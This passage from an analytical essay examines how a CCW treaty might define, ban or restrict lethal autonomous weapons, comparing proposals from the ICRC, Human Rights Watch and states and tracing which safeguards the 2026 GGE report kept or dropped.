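The dispute also affects the duty to verify targets. The ICRC holds that people must complete the legal judgements before they activate an autonomous weapon. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the specific person or object the attack will hit. If a machine does the identifying after launch, verification can't be complete at launch. This account of the facts is convincing, but it leaves an uncomfortable gap because the duty continues when no person may be watching.

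### Six cases and a wider category

In *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems* (2019), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 suggested starting from a broader category, all weapons that use sensors and target profiles to determine when and where to apply force. States would prohibit some of these weapons and put obligations on the use of the rest, without first having to agree on what autonomy or human control is.

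The table applies both approaches to six cases. For paragraph 25 it uses only the main sentence, without the June exclusion.

| Case | What it does | Paragraph 25 | Moyes's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Explodes when a person steps on it | Probably outside, because it reacts without choosing | Inside |
| Ship's defensive gun | Detects, tracks and shoots at missiles and aircraft | Probably inside, because it can shoot down crewed aircraft | Inside |
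| Anti-radar loitering munition | Searches an area for radar signals that match its library | Inside, if the strike can kill people | Inside |
| Missile that locks on after launch | Uses its own sensor to find a target the operator intended | Outside if it can pursue only that target, otherwise unclear | Probably inside |
| Networked sensor | Sends data about possible targets to other equipment | Outside on its own, unclear as part of a network | Only as part of a weapon |
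| Target-recommendation software | Proposes targets to a person | Outside while a person has to approve each attack | Outside |

The mine is the oddest result, since it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that a mine doesn't select anything, because it responds to pressure without comparing possible targets. One could answer that a mine has a very crude target profile, which is anything heavy enough to set it off. The group's practice is a firmer basis for leaving mines out. For example, the United States told the group that the CCW's amended mines protocol already provides a sound legal framework for them.

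The Phalanx gun, in service on warships since 1980, carries out every step from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed, without input from its crew. Britain argued in 2018 that the gun still doesn't select targets, because it works from parameters that a controller has set. That argument is too broad, since it would also exclude from the definition the Harpy, which attacks radars that match its stored list. Norway said the definition could include defensive guns without causing difficulties, because they raise no particular concern about human control.

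The word "capable" may extend the definition to missiles that lock on after launch. The operator usually fires such a missile at a known target and expects the sensor to find it. But Sari notes that if the operator widens the search settings, the missile may lock on to any target of a given class within an area. It then resembles a Harpy. A missile that allows both settings is arguably a LAWS whichever one is used, which may explain why China worried that the definition would cover existing missiles.

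An attack reported from eastern Ukraine is a more direct case than any of the six. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that people had selected the area and AI had identified the targets in it: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If this account is accurate, the main sentence of paragraph 25 clearly covers the attack. But a lawyer for the army could argue that "the soldiers in that field" were a specific group of targets, and the June exclusion would then, absurdly, have put the swarm outside the definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

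Moyes's approach avoids many of these arguments by including nearly everything in the category and leaving the hard choices for the rules. That seems the better way to draft. Pakistan and Norway argued similarly in August that a broad characterization does little harm by itself because it imposes no obligations. But governments that rely on defensive guns and homing missiles have to trust that later rules will treat those weapons leniently, and many evidently don't. Moyes thought in 2019 that the CCW's consensus practice would prevent agreement on such a structure. The group has since agreed on elements that combine prohibitions with other restrictions, but only for a narrower category than his.

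### How far Protocol I helps

In the Lieber Institute article on lessons from the CCW, Natalie Nunn uses Protocol I to argue that a rule can single out a feature, since the protocol bans one property of fragments without banning fragmentation weapons in general. Nunn argues that states could likewise prohibit the delegation of target selection and engagement "beyond meaningful human control" without banning drones or missiles.

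The comparison is less useful for drafting. Whether X-rays can detect a fragment is a physical fact that a doctor can check without knowing who fired the weapon or how. Autonomy is a relation between a machine and the people using it, and whether their control is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement. The trigger in the mines protocol is a closer model, and paragraph 25 follows it fairly closely, replacing presence, proximity or contact with "identifying, selecting, and engaging".

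### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system proposes, and a person decides. At the mildest end, in an example from UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, software draws an operator's attention to notable objects in a camera's view and can't respond to them itself. Armies now use much more ambitious versions. Sari describes three:

- **Project Maven**, a US Defense Department programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects for human analysts.
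- **Habsora**, an Israeli system whose name means "the Gospel", reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data. It can confirm, for example, that a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it suggests a target.
- **Lattice**, made by the American company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into a single picture of the battlefield.

None of these systems applies force, and a human makes at least one decision between their output and an attack, so they fall outside paragraph 25. The August 2024 draft might have covered them, because it included systems that "support the accomplishment" of the critical functions, but the group had removed those words by November. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint noted growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

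The human may decide very little. Sari observes that some systems reduce the operator's task to confirming what the software has found. An officer who receives 300 recommendations during a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. Under NATO doctrine, staff should assess the accuracy of the intelligence, check that the target is a lawful military objective and that the rules of engagement permit the attack, and positively identify the target before firing. In two minutes the officer can probably compare a photograph with a map reference, but can't find out whether an informant was reliable. According to Sari, judging sources is also one of the steps that machines do worst, so the officer skips a step where human judgment is most needed.

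As worded, paragraph 25 sets no minimum standard for an "intervention", so a click after two seconds counts as much as an hour of analysis. The word "capable" partly remedies this. Anduril advertises Lattice as connecting thousands of sensors and "effectors", a term that includes weapons. If such a network can pass a target straight to a weapon when somebody switches off the approval step, the combination is capable of acting alone and falls inside the definition. But if engineers build in an approval button that nobody can bypass, the system stays outside the definition, even if operators press the button with little thought.

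The December 2025 text has the same gap. It urged states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only in LAWS. The bias is at least as serious in decision-support systems, where the only safeguard is a person's willingness to disagree with the software.

Drafters could respond by defining "intervention" as a real judgement about each target. That would make many decision-support systems weapons for legal purposes and bring much of military intelligence under the treaty, which the main military powers would almost certainly refuse. Separate duties for recommendation software seem more practical. States could require enough time and information for each approval, and records of how often people reject the software's advice. A rejection rate close to zero would give investigators a reason to check whether approval was nominal, though it could also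 mean that the software was very good.

### Police and border guards

The opening of the August draft limited the definition to "the scope of the application of the CCW". That scope is armed conflict, so a CCW protocol could cover a drone that finds and attacks people when an army uses it in a war, but not when police use the same model against a crowd.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that if states develop autonomous weapons against people, those weapons may spread to law enforcement and other security work. The rules there are stricter than in war, where a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger. Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A target profile can describe what a person looks like or carries, but it is very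 hard to see how it could establish that nothing short of force would work, since that depends on what the person does next and on whether officers can talk, wait or retreat.

A new protocol can set its own scope, so it could in principle cover policing, but the politics are unpromising. In August, Türkiye objected even to a reference to "international law" in a paragraph of the draft because it wanted the text confined to IHL.

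A rule on development would narrow the gap without mentioning the police. The ICRC asked the group to prohibit states from developing, as well as using, autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact". The CCW's definition of a mine includes the same phrase. If armies and their suppliers could not develop such weapons, police forces would have fewer to buy. But a company could still develop one for the police alone, and only human rights law or national legislation could prevent it.

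## What would an outright prohibition prohibit?

What a prohibition would cover depends on who proposes it, because "ban" has meant at least four different rules. The widest would outlaw all autonomous weapons. Narrower versions would outlaw only those that target people, those whose effects nobody can understand, predict and explain, or those that no army could use lawfully. The ban on weapons that target people draws the most useful boundary. Banning weapons that no army could use lawfully would change very little, because they are already unlawful.

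### From one total ban to several partial ones

Campaigners originally demanded a total ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons" would answer all its concerns. In a message to the GGE, quoted in Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" morally repugnant. Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

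These demands were narrower than they sound, because by "fully autonomous" the campaigners meant weapons that attack without meaningful human control. That arguably excludes a ship's gun with an attentive crew. Guterres added that no country or armed force favoured such weapons. If he was right, governments were probably thinking of something far more advanced than a drone that looks for trucks.

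The main advocates have since moved to partial bans. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs. It would ban those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. States would have to make sure that nobody could use the rest without such control. Stop Killer Robots takes the same position. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that the two bans are independent, so a weapon that targets people would be illegal even if its user had meaningful control over it. Guterres now also asks for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

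Some governments proposed longer lists in 2021. The Group of 10, which included Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted a CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel ones, and any that lacked sufficient predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Brazil, Chile and Mexico added weapons whose use leaves nobody to hold responsible.

### Does anyone have to be able to explain the weapon?

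The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose design prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It derives this from the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, because a user who cannot tell what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a specific military objective. The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, and about complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from interactions between the drones.

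How much this ban would cover depends on what "explain" means. Suppose an army's tests show that a drone's recognition model mistakes civilian trucks for military ones in 2% of cases under certain conditions. The army can predict roughly how often this will happen, but its engineers may be unable to say why the model mistook a particular truck. Requiring a full explanation would outlaw most weapons that rely on machine learning to recognize targets, while accepting good statistics would allow those that had been well tested.

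The GGE on LAWS chose a weaker test in its December 2025 draft, which prohibited using a LAWS if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This test drops the requirement to explain and makes legality depend on where and how an army uses the weapon. It is easier for armies to accept, but it regulates particular attacks and leaves the weapon itself legal.

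### A ban on what is already illegal

The same draft prohibited the use of any LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or is "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Critics say this adds little, because IHL already forbids such use, whether a person or a machine picks the target. Türkiye joined the consensus in September 2026 on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

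The word "incapable" is also open to interpretation. The ICRC reads the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons to mean that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. A government defending a person-seeking drone could argue that one lawful use is enough, such as attacking a remote trench full of soldiers who are unhurt and still fighting.

One paragraph of the December draft would also have asked states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that armies cannot use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. During the final week of talks, In den Bosch removed this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Human Rights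 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, but lost language on design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability.

Restating the law still has some value because governments then find it harder to claim that old rules do not apply to new software. But CCW members already affirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to these weapons, so the gain is small.

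### The ICRC's two tiers

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC accepted the GGE's draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions so that the text would do more than repeat IHL. The first, in the upper tier (prohibitions), would forbid states to develop or use LAWS that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The second, in the lower tier (restrictions), would limit the targets of all other LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships.

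The first addition covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not defend an attack on soldiers by saying the drone was designed to find trucks. The phrase about target profiles also seems to cover drones that search for helmets or a particular mobile phone, because they are in practice searching for a person. But the addition does not mention production, stockpiling or transfer, all of which the Ottawa Convention bans for anti-personnel mines.

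The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about civilians, about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and about the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also expects that armed groups would acquire or modify such weapons, as they have done with other weapons.

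The second addition deals with objects whose status changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. If the bus returns to civilian use after someone launches the weapon but before the strike, the weapon will hit a protected object. Tanks raise this problem much less. Earlier drafts contained the restriction, but the group had removed it by summer 2026.

This second rule would in effect ban autonomous attacks on everything else, although the ICRC calls it a restriction. An army could not use an autonomous drone against a bridge, a hotel with troops in it or the propane tanks at a petrol station. Together, the two additions would leave armies with a short list of permitted targets, so the ICRC's position is closer to the old campaign for a total ban than its language suggests.

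Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people were willing to wait for it. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots complained that the draft lacked this ban, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. But in the final round of talks, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to leave the ban for the treaty negotiations. The Review Conference then failed to launch those negotiations. About two weeks later, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

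### Dignity and the tank crew

The moral case for a ban rests largely on human dignity. Peter Asaro, a scholar quoted by Human Rights Watch, argues that dignity depends on the outcome, on how someone decides to kill, and on who has the standing to decide. A moral agent must recognize the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and reflect on the reasons for killing before concluding that they justify it. On this view, software cannot do any of this. Human Rights Watch therefore holds that even a machine that protected human life adequately could not respect human dignity. Unlike arguments about mistaken identity, this one does not weaken as the software improves.

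One objection is that much of ordinary warfare fails Asaro's test. A gun crew firing at a map reference twenty kilometres away does not reflect on the life of any particular soldier there. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone at least decided to fire at those soldiers at that place and time, whereas whoever launches a person-seeking drone decides only that anyone who matches a description may die. But this is a difference of degree, and it shrinks as the search area gets smaller and the flight shorter.

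The ICRC's proposals would allow software to select a tank with several people inside. But if selection by a machine violates human dignity, it violates the crew's as much as that of a soldier on foot. The ICRC's legal argument better justifies treating the two cases differently, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective when the weapon arrives, whereas a soldier may have dropped his rifle. Dignity is therefore a serious reason to want some ban, but it doesn't help much in deciding what the ban should cover.

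It is also disputed whether the moral argument reflects existing law or calls for something new. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay by a committee of robotics and arms control specialists, proposes a "Principle of Human Control" and describes it as new, compatible with the laws of war but not derived from them. Human Rights Watch relies partly on the Martens Clause, an older rule that protects people in cases no treaty covers by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRAC essay seems more realistic, because the GGE's December draft repeated the Martens Clause nearly word for word and contained no ban on targeting people, so at least some states see no such ban in the clause.

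### A clear line, stigma and excuses

A ban would also leave less to a commander's own judgement than existing law does. Brian Cox, who opposes a separate treaty, explains in the Lieber Institute article that the proportionality rule depends on the harm an attacker expected, so a commander whose autonomous weapon causes excessive civilian deaths has not necessarily broken it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about criminal law, which requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a jammed drone kills people in a way no one could foresee or observe.

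Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, launching one would be a breach, whatever the commander expected to happen. This is probably the best practical argument for a prohibition. Critics can reply that lawyers would argue about the definition instead, as they did with the words "primarily designed" in Protocol III. Some would, but whether a drone was searching for people is a much narrower question than whether civilian deaths were excessive.

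Supporters also expect a ban to create stigma that affects states outside the treaty. As evidence, Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that the United States had carried out only one strike with cluster munitions since states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, even though it had never joined. American policy has since become more permissive, so stigma may fade when a war makes the weapon useful. Sauer objects that autonomy lacks the recognizable hardware that stigma needs. But stigma can also attach to an act, and a machine that attacks people is easier to condemn than one that attacks radars. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that machines should not be allowed to kill.

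Stigma also requires someone to blame, and a government can claim that a pilot was flying the drone. Stigma will therefore probably do more to stop armies from openly buying and advertising such weapons than from using them secretly.

### What armies would give up

Cox reminds advocates that the law of war also serves military necessity, and considers it reasonable for an army to want autonomous weapons that can attack enemy soldiers as well as equipment while keeping its own troops safer. This is a strong argument against a total ban, but a weaker one against a ban on targeting people, which would still allow autonomous missile defence and attacks on armour. Even under that narrower ban, an army facing infantry on foot under heavy jamming would lose a useful weapon.

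A 2021 report by a US commission on AI and national security, quoted by Cox, said that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian casualties. Cox points out that fewer accidents are not the same as better compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch doubts that machines can recognize surrender, since this may require reading a tone of voice, a facial expression or a local custom. Machines may eventually be able to do this, and a permanent ban would then rule out a weapon that made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced.

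However, much of the benefit is available without a person-seeking weapon. Engineers could program an assisted drone to break off its attack if it detects a child, even after a pilot has picked the target, and no version of the ban would prevent this. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions, within limits, to help them apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

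Weapons already in service pose a problem mainly for a total ban. Cox gives the example of the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can be semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on its mode. A literal total ban would force its crew to switch off the mode that may matter most in a heavy attack. A ban on targeting people would not apply to the C-RAM, because it targets projectiles.

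Opponents are more persuasive when they argue that software can easily reverse a ban. A member could keep vehicle-seeking drones and prepare an update that makes them search for people. Banning development, as the ICRC proposes, helps less than it seems to, because a drone has to recognize people to avoid them. A breach depends on whether the program steers the drone towards the people it recognizes or away from them, so neither the training pictures nor the label "person" in the software proves one. A ban could keep person-seeking attacks out of an army's orders and training, but it could not remove the technical ability to carry them out. Limits on how long or where a drone may search have the same weakness.

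Another worry is that a ban would restrain law-abiding states but not their enemies. The CCW reduces this problem because parties to a protocol must follow it against a state outside it only if that state accepts and applies its rules too. The Ottawa Convention binds its members whoever the enemy is, which is one reason Ukraine's position became so difficult. A state that fears unequal compliance should therefore find a ban easier to accept in a CCW protocol than in a separate treaty like the Ottawa Convention.

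### Four drones under four bans

The table shows how each ban would apply to the four configurations of the imaginary drone. The piloted and assisted versions share a column because a person chooses the target in both.

| Ban on | Piloted and assisted | Vehicle-seeking | Person-seeking | What an outsider would have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Whether a person chose the target |
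| Weapons that target people | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Whether a person chose the target and, if not, whether the software was looking for people |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can understand, predict and explain | Allowed | Depends on design and testing | Depends on design and testing | How the software works and what its tests showed |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Whether the weapon has any lawful use |

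A ban on unpredictable weapons can miss the attacks that worry people most. The maker of the swarm used near Bakhmut said that everything in the chosen area would be dead, and if that is accurate, the effects were easy to predict. The ban would still be useful against badly tested software, but engineers and legal reviewers would have to apply it, because a lieutenant in the field cannot judge whether a recognition model is explainable.

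For that lieutenant, a total ban is the simplest order, which is never to launch a drone unless a pilot has marked the target. A ban on targeting people is almost as simple, since the order would be never to set a drone to search for people. An army could also give this order without switching off its air defences. The ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully gives the lieutenant no new instruction.

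All of these bans would be hard to check from outside. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a drone flies under jamming, outsiders cannot verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. If investigators recover a drone with readable code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, a ban on targeting people gives them something fairly definite to look for, an instruction to attack whatever the model labels as a person. To prove that a weapon was unpredictable, they would also need the developer's test results. Whether it had any lawful use is a legal question that they could not answer from the wreckage.

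### Does a ban avoid the definition problem?

An outright prohibition mainly makes the definition of an autonomous weapon matter more. If a treaty only required better testing or record-keeping, a government could accept a vague definition, because having a missile wrongly counted as autonomous would mean some extra paperwork. Under a total ban, it would have to give up the missile, which gives governments the strongest reason to fight over each word of the definition.

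Cox argued in the Lieber Institute article that sensible regulation of autonomous weapons requires first sorting them by purpose, degree of autonomy in each mode, what autonomy contributes and how the software works. He also found "meaningful human control" too imprecise. In his view, people make the C-RAM's targeting decisions even when it fires by itself, because its software applies the judgement of the engineers who wrote it. If that counts as control, hardly any weapon lacks it, and a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would prohibit almost nothing. Advocates can answer that a programmer who has never seen the battlefield cannot judge what is lawful there. That is a good reply, but it shows how much such a ban would depend on agreeing what "meaningful" means.

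A ban on targeting people avoids several of these disputes. It does not matter whether a ship's gun, a homing missile or a Harpy counts as autonomous, because none of them searches for people. The ban still needs a rule for vehicles with exposed riders. A drone that searches for motorcycles will nearly always find a person on one, and it is unclear from the ICRC's wording whether the drone's target profile "represents" the rider.

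A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still need to define autonomy, or it would also outlaw rifles. Defining it reopens the disputes over two-second approvals and the "group of targets" exclusion in the June 2026 draft. A commander could use such an approval or the exclusion to get round the ban, so the treaty would have to state at least that a person must choose each human target individually.

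## Could limits on use and human control work where a ban would not?

Limits could work for weapons that no military will give up, such as ships' missile defences, because a military can accept rules on where, when and against what a weapon may fire and still keep it in service. The GGE accepted this idea in September 2026, but its report sets no numerical limits. Several of the more specific safeguards were dropped during 2026, and an outsider could check very little of what remains.

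### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures states should take to ensure it. The vehicle-seeking drone, which an operator launches into a search area to find and attack a military truck, shows what each measure would do. The adopted report covers this drone. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded the understanding, hours before adoption, that a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class is still a LAWS.

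The first measure was a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and weighs ethical considerations. Before launching the drone, an officer would have to decide whether it would be lawful to attack any truck that might match.

The second was to limit the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Limiting the drone to tanks would keep it from attacking pickups that soldiers have borrowed. Duration matters because the officer's knowledge goes out of date, and a road empty at three in the morning may be full of cars by seven. A larger search area usually contains more civilian vehicles. The number of engagements hardly matters for a drone that blows itself up, but matters a lot for a gun or for a server that directs forty drones.

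Third, the system should not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters, such as the search area or target class, without a person's intervention. This includes changes made through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, a drone that found no trucks could extend its search to the next village, and the other limits would have little effect.

The fourth measure required that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. An army could therefore satisfy the text by relying on a radio command alone. That safeguard would fail when the enemy jams a drone's radio link, which is when the army most wants autonomy. Only a built-in timer would help then.

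The last measure restricted the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC cites this clause as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is looser, and a government could argue that a hotel full of troops is also a military object.

The draft also included provisions for states to test the weapons, train commanders and operators, reduce bias in training data, and provide controls that people can understand. Most of these provisions used the word "should".

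### Control over the weapon or over its effects

For the ICRC, "human control" means that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of the particular attack. During the final week, it told the group that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, according to another United Nations transcript. On this view, an officer can have enough control over a drone that nobody can call back, provided that the area, time limit and target class make its effects foreseeable.

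One proposed amendment went further, requiring that people be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Singapore is right about air defence, but an operator has plenty of time to intervene when a drone circles for twenty minutes, if its link works. A treaty could require that people be able to intervene wherever time and communications allow.

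Delegations also argued about word order. Israel disliked "human judgement and control" because the phrase suggested continuous supervision, and welcomed the change to "control and human judgment". Portugal wanted to make clear that control is inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. The new order makes it easier to count software that keeps a drone inside its search area as a form of control, which is reasonable as long as a person chose the area.

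The United States had earlier tried to avoid the term altogether, proposing "good faith human judgement and care" in March (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Good faith and care describe a commander's honesty and diligence, but neither requires that anyone be able to limit what the weapon does. Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak, and the adopted report does require control.

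### What the final report kept and lost

In den Bosch presented the adopted report at a preparatory meeting the following week, where several delegations listed what they thought was missing. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, using the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Türkiye's statement just before adoption, and accounts by Human Rights Watch and the ICRC.

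| Provision | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Who described the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Necessary for lawful use | Kept, as "control and human judgment" | In den Bosch, United States |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| Limits on scale | States should limit targets, time, area and strikes | Some measures kept, with less practical guidance | In den Bosch, Panama |
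| Military objects only | States should restrict use to them | Deleted by July | ICRC |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | No significant change without a person | Missing | France |
| Deactivation | By a person and/or automatically | Apparently kept | Not on France's list of missing elements |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | Kept, with "must" | Türkiye |
| Legal review of modified weapons | "Should", if the impact is significant | Missing | France, United States |
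| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | General aim kept, technical detail missing | In den Bosch, France |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| Investigation of incidents | States must have effective internal mechanisms | Shortened | In den Bosch |

Legal review is the one provision that became firmer, but Türkiye said it understood "must" to reflect only the obligations each state already has.

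The clause on mission parameters seems to have been dropped in the final hours. Türkiye's statement still referred to it and recorded the understanding that it would not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within limits a person had authorized. A week later, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing elements.

The measures on scale had been getting weaker all week. Suggestions from In den Bosch left out the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making essential safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, wanted the measures to depend on context and denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered them all necessary for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying by case.

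Press reports about the deletions are mostly accurate but need some correction. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced three safeguards out of the text on the final day: a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack.

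The first claim fits the drafts of summer 2026, but neither word appears in the December text, which required only that people understand the weapon and can adequately anticipate its effects. The later July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September In den Bosch was still defending terms that some delegations did not accept as agreed IHL language, and that Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. So the group did remove these requirements at the very end. The claim about ethics holds for both drafts.

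The third claim is doubtful as worded. The December draft required a person to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the July version similarly. A person could make that assessment before launch, without seeing any particular target. A duty to approve every target would have gone much further, because a weapon that always requires such approval isn't a LAWS. The lost safeguard was more likely the broader duty of assessment.

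Human Rights Watch slightly overstated one change when it reported that the final text narrowed the applicable law from all international law to IHL alone. In den Bosch described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase that follows the CCW's preamble and can include human rights law where that law still applies in war.

### Putting numbers on a truck-seeking drone

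As the ICRC pointed out, even before the final cuts the measures set no maximum area or time. The 1996 mines protocol, by contrast, has deadlines and failure rates. Comparable limits for the vehicle-seeking drone might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| What the rule limits | Possible limit | How engineers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 4 square kilometres | Test flights, including with satellite navigation jammed |
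| Duration | 20 minutes, after which at most 1 drone in 1,000 can still attack | Repeated runs of the timer on a bench |
| Attacks | One per launch | Inspection of the warhead and the launch software |
| Recognition | At most 2% of civilian trucks mistaken for military ones | Pictures and test flights the developer has not seen |

The timer is the closest parallel to mines. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is practical because they can test the timer without flying the drone. The area limit is harder to guarantee, since a drone that loses satellite navigation may not detect that it has left the area. The rule would have to require the drone to break off the attack whenever it cannot reliably determine its position.

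Recognition is the hardest. About 150 error-free trials would support a 2% limit, but only for the conditions in which engineers ran them. Snow, smoke and dusk each need their own tests, and the enemy will disguise its trucks in ways nobody tested.

The same error rate also creates different risks in different places. Suppose the errors are independent and the drone examines five civilian trucks before it finds a military one. The chance that it mistakes at least one of them for a military truck is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With fifty civilian trucks, it is about 64%. Software that is acceptable in a desert could therefore be reckless to use on a busy road, and laboratory certification cannot establish where an officer will use it.

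Numerical limits, such as a maximum search area, would work best as outer bounds within which the officer must still judge the situation. They would also have to differ between weapons, because an anti-submarine weapon in an empty stretch of ocean might safely search an area a hundred times larger than a drone near a town could. Negotiators could put separate limits for a few classes of target in a technical annex, as they did for mines.

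This makes "context-appropriate" a defensible standard, but one that is very hard to enforce on its own. A user whose drone flies for 21 minutes has broken a 20-minute limit, but if the rule is only that the duration must suit the context, the user can always offer a reason why 21 minutes was appropriate.

### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to carry out a legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. States conduct these reviews themselves, no outside body checks them, and the results need not be published. Türkiye and the United States are not members, although the Pentagon carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

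A reviewer can rely on an artillery shell staying much the same, but reviewing a drone requires test results for a particular version of its software in a particular setting. A UNODA announcement of a SIPRI briefing identifies procurement as the stage at which armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A purchase contract can also require the manufacturer to hand over test data, which is much harder to obtain after delivery.

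The December draft called for another review if a modification had a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. States could not agree on this. The United States said afterwards that the group had needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications.

It can be hard to tell which updates to the drone need legal review. Correcting the battery display doesn't, while adding "person" to the list of targets clearly does. Other updates are harder to judge. Lowering the minimum confidence score from 90% to 70% changes a single number but could make false matches far more common. Retraining the recognition model on 10,000 new pictures of the same military trucks doesn't change the target list or the settings, but it may make the model worse at something it used to do well.

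The size of an update is thus a poor guide to its importance, and measured behaviour would be a better trigger for a new legal review. Engineers would repeat a fixed set of tests after every update to targeting software, and a new review would follow if the results fell outside the range that the last reviewer accepted. A new target class or a wider kind of mission would require a review regardless of the results. Computers can run much of this testing overnight, so it needn't stop an army from updating its drones every week. The reviewer would have to keep some test pictures secret, because a developer who knows them all can train the model to pass.

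Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) urged the group in March to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to these provisions, because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument. That would strengthen the duty to review, but it would not let anyone else see the reviews.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

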